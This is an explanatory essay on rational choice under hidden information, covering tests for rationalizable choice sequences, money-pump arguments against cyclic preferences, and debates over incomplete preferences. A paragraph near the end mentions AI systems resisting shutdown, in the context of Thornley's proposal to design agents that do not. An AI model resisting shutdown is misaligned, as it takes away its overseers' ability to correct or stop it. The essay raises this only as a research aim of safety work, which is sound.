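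If a sequence is not rationalizable, then for every joint distribution of recommendations and hidden states that gives the sequence positive probability, some deviation rule makes the agent better off. The rule may differ between distributions, just as the diner's best alternative to the café depended on her belief. De Oliveira and Lamba prove a lemma, similar to the min-max theorem, that gives one rule for all the distributions. The usual theorem doesn't apply directly because the set of these distributions excludes the boundary where the sequence has zero probability.

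This one rule has to be an improvement even when the distribution puts almost all its weight on some other sequence in a particular state, so it can't make any sequence worse in any state. It also has to be an improvement when the weight is on the original sequence, so it must strictly improve on that sequence in every state. These are the two conditions for true dominance.

An observer can look for a deviation rule with a linear program, an optimization problem of a kind that computers solve routinely. The unknowns are the probabilities that the rule replaces each sequence with each of the others, and all the conditions are linear in these probabilities. De Oliveira and Lamba report that if the agent is deciding when to stop and has two actions in each period, the observer needs to check only as many rules as there are periods.

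In the 2019 version of their paper, de Oliveira and Lamba add that a single rule can dominate all the truly dominated sequences. It chooses at random among rules that each dominate one of these sequences. None of those rules makes anything worse, and each truly dominated sequence has some chance of being improved.

### When waiting is rational

All three of the CEO's possible sequences of choices are rationalizable. In a second example from de Oliveira and Lamba, at least one sequence is not. A firm can bet on technology X or technology Y now, or wait and bet later. Waiting multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

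| Better technology | X now | Y now | Wait, then X | Wait, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

The firm may be waiting to find out which bet to make. Both ways of waiting appear dominated, because making the same bet at once always pays more. But the strategy "make now the bet you would have made later" is not adapted, because it may depend on information the firm doesn't have yet.

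The rule "If you were about to wait, bet on X now" is adapted. It guarantees the firm at least 3, while waiting earns at most 5δ, so waiting is irrational if δ is below 3/5. The rule "If you were about to wait, toss a coin between X and Y now" raises this threshold to 4/5. It earns 4 on average whichever technology is better, which is more than 5δ if δ is below 4/5. The coin toss then beats both ways of waiting in both states, so waiting is not rationalizable.

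For any δ of 4/5 or more, we can describe information that makes waiting rational. Suppose the firm initially thinks the two technologies are equally likely to be better, and expects to learn which is better before the second period. Betting now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5δ, which is at least 4. The threshold is therefore exactly 4/5. An observer who assumes the firm is rational can also infer, if it waits, that its discount factor δ is at least 4/5.

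The threshold also depends on the firm's attitude to risk. Suppose the payoffs in the table are sums of money and the firm's utility is the square root of its payoff. The coin toss is then worth (√5 + √3)/2, or about 1.98, and waiting is worth at most √(5δ), so waiting is now rationalizable for any δ above about 0.787. The firm is averse to the risk of betting before it knows more, which gives it more reason to wait.

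De Oliveira and Lamba prove that this holds generally. If a sequence is not rationalizable for an agent with a given utility function, it is not rationalizable for any less risk-averse agent. So an observer who underestimates an agent's risk aversion may conclude that no information could explain her choices when some could.

### What records of many agents add

A single CEO can't fail the test, but a large group of CEOs can. Suppose many of them face projects with the same payoffs, and a share q of those who make the first investment then pull back. Each of these loses 1. The others make at most 2 each, and they make that only if conditions are good for all of them. Since a CEO could have had 0 by never investing, starting can be optimal only if

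2(1 − q) − q ≥ 0,

which means that q is at most 2/3.

The share can reach 2/3. Suppose each CEO initially thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely, and gets a report after the first round. The report is always bad when conditions are bad, and is good with probability 2/3 when they are good. The overall probability of a bad report is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. After a bad report, conditions are good with probability 1/4, which is just low enough to make pulling back as good as continuing. The expected payoff from starting is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, so starting is just worthwhile. If more than 2/3 of those who start pull back, no information can explain the record.

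De Oliveira and Lamba's Theorem 3 extends this argument to any decision problem in which the observer knows how often agents choose each sequence but never learns the hidden states. For a given deviation rule, the observer calculates how much the rule would add to each sequence's payoff in the worst state for the rule, then averages these amounts, weighting each by the share of agents who chose that sequence. If the average is positive for some rule, no information can explain the shares. For the CEOs, the rule "never invest" adds 1 to the payoff of each CEO who pulled back and, in the worst state, subtracts 2 from the payoff of each CEO who continued.

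An observer who also learns the hidden states can identify more cases in which no information could explain the choices. Suppose 100 CEOs start, of whom 50 pull back and 50 continue. This passes the previous test, because 1/2 is less than 2/3. But suppose only 25 of the 50 projects that continued met good conditions. Those who continued then earned 0 on average, those who pulled back lost 1, and the whole group would have done better by never investing. For data of this kind, Theorem 2 replaces the worst state with the states that actually occurred. It shows that no information can explain the data if and only if some deviation rule would have raised the average payoff.

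If δ is at least 4/5, every firm can rationally wait, but they can't all then choose X. If they were all going to choose X whatever they heard, they should have done so at once. De Oliveira and Lamba show that the largest share of firms that can rationally wait and then choose X is 3 − 2/δ. For δ = 0.9, this is 7/9, or about 78%.

This share can be reached as follows. Suppose each firm again starts with even odds. If X is better, its signal always points to X. If Y is better, the signal points to Y with probability 1 − α and to X with probability α. Waiting is worth 5δ − αδ to the firm, and this value has to be at least 4, so α can be at most 5 − 4/δ. The share of firms that choose X is 1/2 + α/2, which equals 3 − 2/δ at the highest possible α.

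A deviation rule shows that the share can't be higher. If δ = 0.9, the rule is to bet immediately instead of waiting, choosing X with probability 0.95 and Y with probability 0.05. A firm that would have waited and chosen X gains 0.4 in either state. A firm that would have waited and chosen Y loses at most 1.4. If more than 7/9 of the waiting firms choose X, the gains outweigh the losses even in the worst case.

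The observer can again use this to estimate the discount factor δ. If 3/4 of all firms wait and then choose X, δ must be at least 8/9, a tighter bound than he could get from a single firm.

A similar calculation shows how often information can lead people to keep working on a task that was not worth starting. De Oliveira and Lamba adapt an example in which an employee earns a reward for finishing a task, which takes one round of effort if it is easy and two if it is hard. Suppose the reward is 3 and each round costs 2. An employee who works both rounds ends up with −1, which is worse than doing nothing, while one who stops after finishing an easy task gets 1. If a share q of the employees who start go on to work both rounds, the average payoff from starting is at most (1 − q) − q. Starting is worthwhile only if this average is at least 0, so a manager who controls what employees learn about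 the task can get at most half of them to work both rounds.

These limits on shares require more assumptions than the test for a single agent. The agents must have the same utility function, and their signals must be independent. The agents can receive different information, because a mixture of rationalizable groups is also rationalizable. Independence matters much more, because if all the CEOs had invested in the same project and heard the same bad news, they could all rationally pull back. The observer would then have to go back to the test for single sequences, which every CEO would pass.

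### When actions bring information

So far the agent's signals have not depended on what she does. This is often unrealistic. A CEO, for example, may learn about a project by investing in it. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, extend the criterion for single sequences to cover such cases.

In one example, an agent chooses left, centre or right in each of two rounds, and her payoff is the sum over both rounds. Left always pays 0. Centre pays 1 in one hidden state and 0 in the other, and right pays the reverse. Suppose the agent chooses left and then centre. Tossing a coin between centre and right in the first round would have added 1/2 on average in either state, without changing her second choice, so her sequence is truly dominated.

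But suppose she learns the state only if she chooses left in the first round. Choosing left then earns her 0 in the first round and 1 for certain in the second. If the two states are equally likely, guessing in both rounds earns 1/2 per round on average, which is also 1 in total. Left is therefore among her best choices, so a truly dominated sequence is rational here. If the second round counted double, left would be strictly better, with a total of 2 against 1.5.

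The deviation rule fails here because she may receive different information once she follows it. Makris and Renou replace true dominance with a stricter condition, sure dominance. It requires a plan for deviating that improves on the sequence in every hidden state, no matter when the agent first deviates or what information she then receives. The plan must also make no other sequence worse under the same conditions. If information may depend on actions, a sequence is rationalizable exactly when it is not surely dominated. Every surely dominated sequence is also truly dominated, but the example shows that the reverse is false.

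The limits for the CEOs and the firms still hold after this change. Under the rules that established them, the agent either never invests or places her bet at once. After that she has no more choices to make, so it doesn't matter what she would have learned.

The diner's case is harder to analyze, because her rule moved her from B to A on Monday and she still had two choices to make. Perhaps she went to B because people there would tell her which rota was in force. Suppose the rota is the same all week and only states 1 and 3 are possible. Going to B makes her Monday meal worth 1 less. If the two states are equally likely, learning the rota raises the expected value of her meal from 2 to 2.5 on Tuesday and from 2.5 to 3 on Wednesday, a total gain of 1. The gain is never larger, whatever probabilities she starts with.

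She can therefore at best break even by going to B, and only if what she learns there lets her choose correctly on both of the other days. In state 1 the right choices are B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and in state 3 they are C on both days. She would never choose C on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, as she did in the cycle. So even information that she could get only at B doesn't explain her choices. If she were going to eat out for another month, what she learned on Monday might make up for a worse meal that day.

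De Oliveira and Lamba also assume that the hidden state is fixed from the start. A fixed state can still describe change over time, such as a week with a different rota for each day. But the assumption excludes cases in which the agent's own actions affect what happens next, such as when a diner's complaint gets a cook dismissed. Makris and Renou's general framework allows for actions that change the state, though their criterion for single sequences keeps it fixed. De Oliveira and Lamba say that nobody has yet extended Theorems 2 and 3 to information that depends on actions.

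### What a failed test rejects

When no information can explain a record, the observer can reject the joint hypothesis that the agent is a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility and has the utility function he attributed to her. He can't tell from the test which part is false. If a firm waits even though he put its discount factor at 0.7, the firm may have made a mistake, or he may have overestimated how much it loses by waiting or left something out of the payoffs, such as the embarrassment of betting on the wrong technology. If he can choose any utility function after seeing the record, no record can fail the test, as the discussion of whole histories showed.

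Even when no information could explain a sequence of choices, the agent may not have cyclic preferences. The diner who goes to B when A is better under every rota has made a dominated choice by Monday evening, before there is any cycle. She may have forgotten how much she likes the cook at A. An observer would have to rule out mistakes like this before concluding that her preferences form a cycle.

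Passing the test shows even less, because a CEO who starts projects on impulse and abandons them out of boredom can leave the same record as one who responded perfectly to the news. De Oliveira and Lamba note that an agent whose beliefs change in ways that Bayes' rule forbids could produce the same set of sequences as a Bayesian, provided the two agree about which states are impossible. We can therefore learn little from a single sequence about how well an agent handles evidence.

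An observer who is unsure of the utility function can still use the criterion if he can narrow the function down to a family, such as those with discount factors between 0 and 1. He tests each one and keeps those for which the record is rationalizable. If the firm waits, he keeps the discount factors from 4/5 to 1. If he also had good reason to think that no firm in the industry has a discount factor above 0.75, no discount factor would remain, and he would have to give up either that belief or the assumption that the firm is rational.

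## When paying to go round a cycle is a mistake

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor whose dean has three contracts. She has accepted a full professorship at $5,000 (A), but would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (B) because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (C) to B, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to C for the same reason. Her preferences form a cycle, like the diner's. (The book uses B and C the other way round.) The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has contract A again and $60 less, and he is ready to start over.

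Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she could look ahead. For simplicity, suppose only the last swap has a fee, and write A⁻ for contract A with the fee paid. She knows that if she held C, she would pay to get A back. Swapping B for C would therefore leave her with A⁻, and she prefers B to A⁻. So she accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard money pump. He also requires the agent to know every offer in advance, because it isn't necessarily irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you do.

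### Money pumps that foresight does not stop

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz showed that a more persistent dean could still get the money. The dean makes three offers in total, and repeats any offer she refuses. She will accept the last offer, whichever swap it is, because she prefers what she would get. If she works backwards from there, she finds that accepting the first offer leads to A⁻ and refusing it leads to C. She prefers A⁻ to C, so she makes all three swaps.

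This reasoning depends on what she would do after refusing the first offer, which a rational agent wouldn't refuse. If she did refuse it, she would have some reason to doubt her own rationality, and she might not trust herself to choose well later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a different series of offers:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will make no more offers.
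2. If she refuses, she can swap A for C at no charge, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for B at no charge.

At the third offer she would take B. That makes the second offer a choice between C and B, and she would take C. The first offer is therefore a choice between A⁻ and C, so she pays the $20. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The agent has to trust herself only at points she could reach by choosing rationally. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. If refusing the second were rational too, she would expect to take B at the third. But she prefers C to B, and accepting the second offer would give her C, so refusing it isn't rational. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to C. Since she prefers A⁻ to C, and accepting the first offer would give her A⁻, refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

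If a one-cent difference never reverses any of her preferences, however much she has already paid, a longer series of offers costs her more than a million dollars. She accepts the first of about 100 million offers, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, even though each later offer is one cent cheaper than the one before.

### The premises

The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* uses six premises to show that strict cycles of any length are irrational:

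- **A strict preference has some margin.** If she prefers A to C, she still prefers it after some payment, perhaps a tiny one.
- **It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could keep for free.**
- **She reasons backwards.** She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least at points that rational choices can reach.
- **Only what she can still reach matters.** Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on options that she has already passed up. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
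- **The series of offers is possible.**
- **Rationality does not depend on luck.** If some preferences would force her into an irrational choice in any possible situation, they are irrational even if she never meets such a dean.

The fifth premise can fail if the descriptions of outcomes include which other options were available. For example, nobody could offer Maurice, the frightened mountaineer, a choice between going to the Alps and the outcome of staying at home after turning down Rome. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about which other options were available. We can therefore describe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward, and someone could offer him a choice between that and the Alps. If his preferences are still cyclic under this description, someone could use a money pump against him.

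Some critics say the argument proves too much, because people with ordinary preferences can also lose money if the offers never end. For example, a trader might keep offering a woman more money and let her stop at any time and keep what she has. If she never stops, she has to return it all and pay a charge. Each offer looks worth accepting, but accepting them all leaves her worse off. Gustafsson replies that if rationality required her to accept every offer, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first one, so rationality can't require it. He only sketches what she should do instead.

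### The objection that she can refuse to start

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist bases a version of the foresight objection on what a state contains. If a state includes everything the agent cares about and money isn't part of it, an agent that has paid to go round the cycle 10,000 times is back where it began and has lost nothing it values.

If the agent does care about money, the state should include how much money it has. The professor goes from "A with $60" to "A with nothing", and no available swap brings the money back, so she never returns to her starting state. She can see that she would end up in a state she likes less than the one she started in, so she can refuse the first swap. An agent that can't plan would lose the money, but it would do badly with ordinary preferences too, so nostalgebraist attributes the loss to the failure to plan, not to the cycle.

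The first half of the objection does not weaken Gustafsson's argument, which already treats A and A⁻ as different outcomes. The second half works against the standard series of swaps but not against the one that begins with a request for $20. In that series, the professor pays because she looks ahead. She expects to end up with C if she refuses, and she prefers A⁻ to C. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, complains that this point "has not quite caught on yet". nostalgebraist admits not knowing what a planning agent with cyclic preferences should do.

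A commenter on nostalgebraist's post gives an example in which planning doesn't help because nobody knows which offer will be the last. A waiter rolls a die after taking an order for pizza. On a six, the customer may change the flavour for $1, and the waiter rolls again. On any other number, the kitchen makes the pizza. If the customer's preferences among three flavours form a cycle, each change is probably the last and seems worth a dollar. If the waiter rolls three sixes in a row (a 1 in 216 chance), she pays $3 and ends up with her original order. The example needs some assumption about how her cyclic preferences extend to gambles, but she can know the rules from the start.

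The professor could still keep her money by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, and then doing so. She has less reason to plan for A⁻ than for any of the other three possible results, because she prefers A both to A⁻ and to C, the only result she likes less than A⁻. But to carry out her plan of refusing every offer, she has to turn down B at the third offer and keep A, even though she prefers B. She would be acting on something other than the options still open to her, so the plan conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

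The post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this premise in effect gives the agent no memory. In a forum discussion of a similar proposal, Gustafsson replied that the agent may remember the earlier offers, but that they give her no reason to reject what she now prefers.

In the book, he considers several ways in which she might keep to the plan:

- If she acts against her preference, she is irrational, because her preference is supposed to include everything she cares about.
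- If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she avoids the loss by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was at fault.
- If she makes herself unable to accept later offers, she is using an extra option that the original problem didn't contain, and the dean could charge her for that as well.
- If she simply hates having been pumped, she cares about a sunk cost, which he considers irrational.

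The last reply, that some things are not worth caring about, is the easiest to resist. Gustafsson acknowledges that it goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, and someone who keeps her resolutions as a matter of pride won't be convinced that she should pay the dean. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) tries to answer the foresight objection with dominance reasoning instead, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't find this quite satisfactory.

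An observer also can't rely on paid cycles to reveal cyclic preferences. If the professor looks ahead, she stops after one swap in the standard series. In the series with the upfront payment, she makes one payment and never leaves A. Her preferences are cyclic, but she doesn't pay to go round a cycle in either series. An observer who sees someone pay to go round a cycle needs to test the choices themselves, and the test has to allow for the person having learned something between choices.

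### When she can wait

The next three cases are invented. In each, a driver is about to leave on a long trip with a car from a dealer. She starts with car A and pays 0.1 for each swap. She swaps A for B, B for C and C for A, paying 0.3 in total. The cases differ in which swaps remain available and in how she learns about the cars.

**Constructed case 1.** A woman cares only about which car she leaves in and the fees she pays. She knows from the start that on each of three days she can exchange the car she has for either of the others. Mechanics send her reports on all three cars, and the reports don't depend on which car she has.

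De Oliveira and Lamba's test requires a deviation rule that improves on her cycle in every hidden state and never does harm. One such rule is to keep A until the last day and then take whichever car her original strategy would have left her with. She can follow this rule because she gets the same reports either way, so by the last day she can work out which car that is.

The rule always gives her the same final car as her original strategy. If that car is A, she pays nothing. If it is B or C, she pays 0.1, and she couldn't have got it for less under her original strategy. Her paid cycle is therefore dominated, because the rule saves her 0.3 when she would have gone round the cycle and never makes her pay more.

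The observer doesn't need to know how much she values each car, because the rule never changes which one she gets. It also doesn't matter if the cars' condition changes during the three days, because she can respond on the last day. So no prior or series of reports can explain why she paid to go round. But the rule depends on her being able to wait.

### When each offer comes once

**Constructed case 2.** The dealer now offers each swap only once, first A for B, then B for C, then C for A. Car A is worth 5 to her. Three states are equally likely: B is worth 10 and C is worth 0, C is worth 10 and B is worth 0, or both are worth 0. After the first swap, she learns from a report whether B is worth 10, and after the second, she learns from another whether C is.

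Her best plan is to swap until she has a good car, and to take A back if neither is good:

| State | What she does | Value after fees |
|---|---|---|
| B is good | Swaps once and keeps B | 9.9 |
| C is good | Swaps twice and keeps C | 9.8 |
| Neither is good | Swaps three times and gets A back | 4.7 |

The plan earns about 8.13 on average (24.4/3), compared with 5 for keeping A. Each swap is the right choice when she makes it. For example, if B turns out to be bad, C is good with probability 1/2, so continuing is worth 7.25 on average, while stopping would leave her with a useless car. In the third state she completes the cycle and pays three fees, although her utilities never changed.

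The dealer offers the driver the same three swaps in the same order as in the standard money pump. Like the professor, the driver knows every offer in advance, and the dealer has no information she lacks. The difference is that she expects news between the offers.

Keeping A would have left her 0.3 better off in every state than going round the cycle. So the cycle is apparently dominated, like the choices of the CEO who invested and then pulled back, but it isn't truly dominated. A rule that stopped her from taking B would leave her 4.9 worse off if B were good. Once she has B, a rule that stopped her from taking C would leave her 9.9 worse off if C were good. And a rule that stopped her from taking A back would leave her with a worthless car in two of the three states.

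An observer could check this explanation by finding out what the reports said. If it is right, the chooser should stop at B whenever the first report is good. If she went on to C after a good report, that report couldn't be her reason for moving.

### When she has to hold a car to learn about it

**Constructed case 3.** As in the first case, every swap is available every day, but now nobody sends her reports. She can learn whether a car is good only by taking it and driving it for a day. A is still worth 5. B and C are each independently worth 10 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

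She tries B first, then C if B is bad, and goes back to A if both are bad. (Trying C first would be just as good.) With probability 1/2 she ends with 9.9, with probability 1/4 she ends with 9.8, and with probability 1/4 she completes the cycle and ends with 4.7. The expected value is

0.5 × 9.9 + 0.25 × 9.8 + 0.25 × 4.7 = 8.575.

Under the rule from the first case, she keeps A until the last day and then takes the car she would have ended up with. The payoffs and available swaps are the same as before, so her cycle still counts as truly dominated. But she can't benefit from the rule now, because if she keeps A, she never finds out which car she would have chosen. Makris and Renou's stricter condition, sure dominance, is the test that applies here.

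The fees can be much higher without making her plan irrational. If each swap cost 2, the same plan would be worth 5.25, which is still more than 5. In a quarter of cases she would pay 6 in fees to get back a car worth only 5 to her. So the size of the loss in a single cycle is a poor guide to whether she made a mistake.

### How often a rational agent can go round

Although one expensive cycle may be reasonable, a rational agent can't expect to keep paying indefinitely for a limited benefit. Suppose the driver can always keep A for free, that A is worth 5 for certain, and that no car is worth more than 10. Her plan must be worth at least as much to her as keeping A:

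expected value of her final car − expected fees ≥ 5.

The first term is at most 10, so her expected fees are at most 5, which is the most she can gain by swapping. This holds for any prior and any information, including information she can get only by swapping.

It also limits how likely she can be to pay a great deal. If total fees of F or more had a probability above 5/F, those cases alone would bring her expected fees above 5. So

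Pr(total fees ≥ F) ≤ 5/F.

One trip round the cycle costs 0.3. A hundred trips cost 30, so the probability that she makes that many is at most 1/6. For a thousand trips, it is at most 1/60. For 16 trips or fewer, the formula puts no limit on the probability, because the fees total less than 5.

In the second and third cases she never goes round twice, because after one trip she knows everything about the cars. A second trip would make sense only if her evidence were less reliable, for example if a good car sometimes drove badly on a cold morning.

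These probabilities are her own, calculated before she starts. One driver could still make a thousand trips through very bad luck, and a driver whose prior is badly wrong may go round far more often than she expected. The limit is more useful when applied to many drivers whose priors match the actual odds and whose cars are independent of each other. If much more than 1/60 of them make a thousand trips, bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

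If she cares only about the car she leaves in, the most she can gain from swapping stays fixed even if the cars keep breaking down and getting repaired, so there is still a limit on her expected fees. If A might break down too, that maximum gain rises from 5 to 10, and the limit on her expected fees rises with it.

The limit on total fees disappears if the diner benefits from what she holds each day and the best option keeps changing. Suppose she has a meal pass for one restaurant and can move it to another each evening for 0.1. The good cook, whose meals are worth 3, works at B on the first day, C on the second and A on the third, then repeats. If she follows him, she gets meals worth 9 every three days and pays 0.3, whereas staying at any one restaurant gets her a good, an average and a poor meal, worth 6 in total. She can go round the cycle for as long as the cook does, even if she knows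 his schedule.

A meal elsewhere is worth at most 2 more to her than a meal at A, so if her preferences are coherent, her expected fees over T days still can't exceed 2T. A fee of 0.1 a day is far below 2 a day, so in this example no number of paid cycles would show that her preferences are incoherent.

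## Internal states that the observer cannot see

The best option can also change because the diner does, even if she knows everything about the food. Suppose the only thing that varies is how hungry she is when she chooses between three dishes:

| Dish | Value when hungry | Value when full |
|---|---|---|
| A: fruit | 2 | 3 |
| B: sandwich | 5 | 1 |
| C: stew | 8 | −2 |

On Monday a diner arrives hungry and chooses a sandwich (B) over fruit (A). On Tuesday she is hungry again and chooses stew (C) over the sandwich. On Wednesday she has already eaten, and she chooses fruit over stew. If we look only at the dishes, her choices form the usual cycle (B over A, C over B, and A over C). Her preferences contain no cycle when we include hunger, because each of the six combinations of dish and hunger has one value.

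Economists call this a state-dependent utility function. The state here is her hunger, which the observer doesn't record.

When she chooses at a given level of hunger, she compares only the values in one column. If we added 100 to every value in the right-hand column, she would make the same choices, so the observer can't tell from them whether she would rather have fruit when full or a sandwich when hungry. He doesn't need that comparison to look for a cycle, but he needs to know how hungry she was each time. A strict cycle among choices she made when equally hungry would be evidence that her preferences are incoherent. If he can assume whatever level of hunger would explain each choice, no set of choices can be evidence of incoherence, so researchers who look for cycles in animals have to consider energy reserves.

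### Agents that keep what they have

Some internal states affect an agent's choices without producing a cycle. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) revisits an agent from Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* Given anchovy and mushroom pizza, the agent prefers whichever it already has, so it never swaps one for the other.

An observer who ignores what the agent already has may see it choose anchovy over mushroom and mushroom over anchovy, which is the shortest possible cycle. An agent with a strict preference cycle would accept each swap, but this one refuses them all, so nobody can charge it for trades that lead back to where it started. Its preferences are path-dependent, because what it ends up with depends on what it had first.

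We can describe it as having no preference between the two toppings. This isn't indifference, because a cent wouldn't make it swap. Wentworth and Lorell show how such gaps can arise when two people share a pizza and each can veto a swap:

| Utility of each topping | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To John | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| To David | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

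Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If the pair's lack of preference in these two cases meant equal utility, all three toppings would have the same utility, which contradicts their preference for pepperoni over mushroom. So no utility function can represent the pair's preferences over toppings. Their preferences also contain no strict cycle, because every swap they accept raises both men's utility, so no series of swaps can return them to where they began.

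*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) gives a similar representation for choice under uncertainty. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of state-dependent expected utilities, instead of one, represents the agent's preferences.

Researchers can sometimes use data about groups to detect such gaps. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so that people may be unable to compare some alternatives. They show that researchers can use aggregate data to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete if they have a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, something that affects choices but is unrelated to unobserved tastes).

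### A market's distribution of wealth

Wentworth's other example is a market, where the internal state is who owns what. Nate Soares works through a version in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility is log₁₀(peppers) + log₁₀₀(mushrooms), so doubling her peppers is worth twice as much to her as doubling her mushrooms. Bob's utility is the same with the two goods swapped.

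Soares miscalculates the equilibrium, so the holdings and offer below are corrected versions of his. Suppose the market price is three peppers for a mushroom. At this price, Alice is content when she has 6 times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob when he has 1.5 times as many. An outsider offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

- If Alice owns almost everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, her utility would change by log₁₀(1.5) − log₁₀₀(2), or about +0.03. The market accepts.
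- If Bob owns almost everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, his utility would change by log₁₀₀(3) − log₁₀(2), or about −0.06. The market refuses.

The price is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the price can't predict the decision.

The market still can't pay to go round a cycle. Suppose it made a series of trades that returned it to its original stock of goods minus a fee and left neither trader worse off. Alice and Bob could then have gone straight to the final division of the goods and shared the fee between them, so they would not have been in equilibrium at the start. We can observe a cycle only if something else, such as a tax or an inheritance, changes the distribution of wealth between trades, just as the diner's choices could cycle only because her hunger changed.

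### Whether missing preferences are a mistake

Soares replies that the observer is looking at the wrong outcomes. Alice gaining 25,000 peppers is a different outcome from Bob gaining them, and the market can value the two differently.

Wentworth's side of the dialogue replies that gaps remain even under this description. For example, suppose Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms in one trade, while Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms in another. Each trade hurts one of them, so the market refuses both, although together they would add 2 peppers without losing any mushrooms. Soares thinks competent traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

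This argument persuaded Wentworth to change his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* applies it to the pizza example. John and David make a contract in which John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they have a 1/2 chance of getting mushroom with the option to swap it for anchovy, and a 1/2 chance of getting anchovy with the option to swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, John expects 1.5 and David expects 2. Under the contract, John expects 2 and David expects 2.5.

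If the second situation has a probability of 3/4, the contract would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. John and David can fix this with a random draw that removes David's veto only 1/3 of the time. This keeps the overall chance of anchovy the same and replaces the 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, so both men gain. Wentworth and Lorell claim that any agent with gaps like these can improve its results by filling them, and that an agent with no such improvements left has a utility function. They present the argument as informal, and it assumes that John and David agree about the chances of each offer.

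In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley objects that the veto rule, rather than the gaps in the pair's preferences, causes the losses. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. John's veto would leave them with mushroom. Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. Under this rule, the pair would make at least the first swap, because both men prefer ending with pepperoni to keeping mushroom. They could still lack a preference between mushroom and anchovy when those are the only options. If they can't foresee the second offer, they don't know what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change.

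Wentworth replied that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, addresses this with a rule for choosing between plans. When several plans are acceptable, the agent picks one that no other acceptable plan beat earlier. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow this rule without carrying out a plan that is worse than another available one, even under uncertainty. In the example with equal chances, the rule would let John and David plan to accept both swaps or only one, but not to refuse both, because accepting both is better for each man.

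A commenter on Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent it describes has completed its preferences at the first step. Petersen thinks several plans may have been permissible at the start, so carrying out one of them doesn't show that the agent strictly preferred it. Petersen also proves that some gaps in the agent's preferences always remain for options it hadn't thought of.

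The dispute matters to AI researchers because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design systems that don't resist being shut down. It remains unsettled, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still argues for incomplete preferences. But the dispute is about gaps in an agent's preferences, and an agent can have such gaps without a strict cycle.

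### A test for learning

One reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested an agent that dislikes each pizza topping as soon as it tries one, and then prefers every topping it hasn't tried. Wentworth answered that this agent has learned something about each topping. He then asked which path-dependent preferences we could explain by learning in a single Bayesian agent with a fixed utility function. He guessed that a criterion existed but didn't give one.

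Bayes' rule provides a test. Before the agent sees an observation o, the average of the beliefs it might end up with equals its present belief:

Σₒ Pr(o) b(s | o) = Σₒ Pr(s and o) = b(s)

For the diner who walked past the restaurant to look for a queue, the average of her possible beliefs after looking is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, which equals her belief before she looked.

An option's expected utility is a weighted average over hidden states, so the same rule applies to it. If U(x) is the expected utility of x now and U′(x) is its expected utility after the news, then

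E[U′(x)] = U(x).

News can make an option look better or worse, but if the agent can expect its valuation to shift in one direction on average, the shift doesn't come from learning.

The option has to be the same each time, including its date, as in "stew at two o'clock tomorrow" rather than just "stew". The probabilities are the agent's own, so an observer who uses actual frequencies has to assume that the agent's prior matches them.

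If the agent's actions don't affect what it will later value, and there are finitely many dates, passing the test after every history is also enough to show that learning could explain the changes in its values. We can let the hidden state be the list of values that the agent will assign to its options on the last date. Its earlier values are then the expected utilities of a Bayesian who is gradually learning what is on the list. The real cause of the changes might still be something else, such as boredom or hunger.

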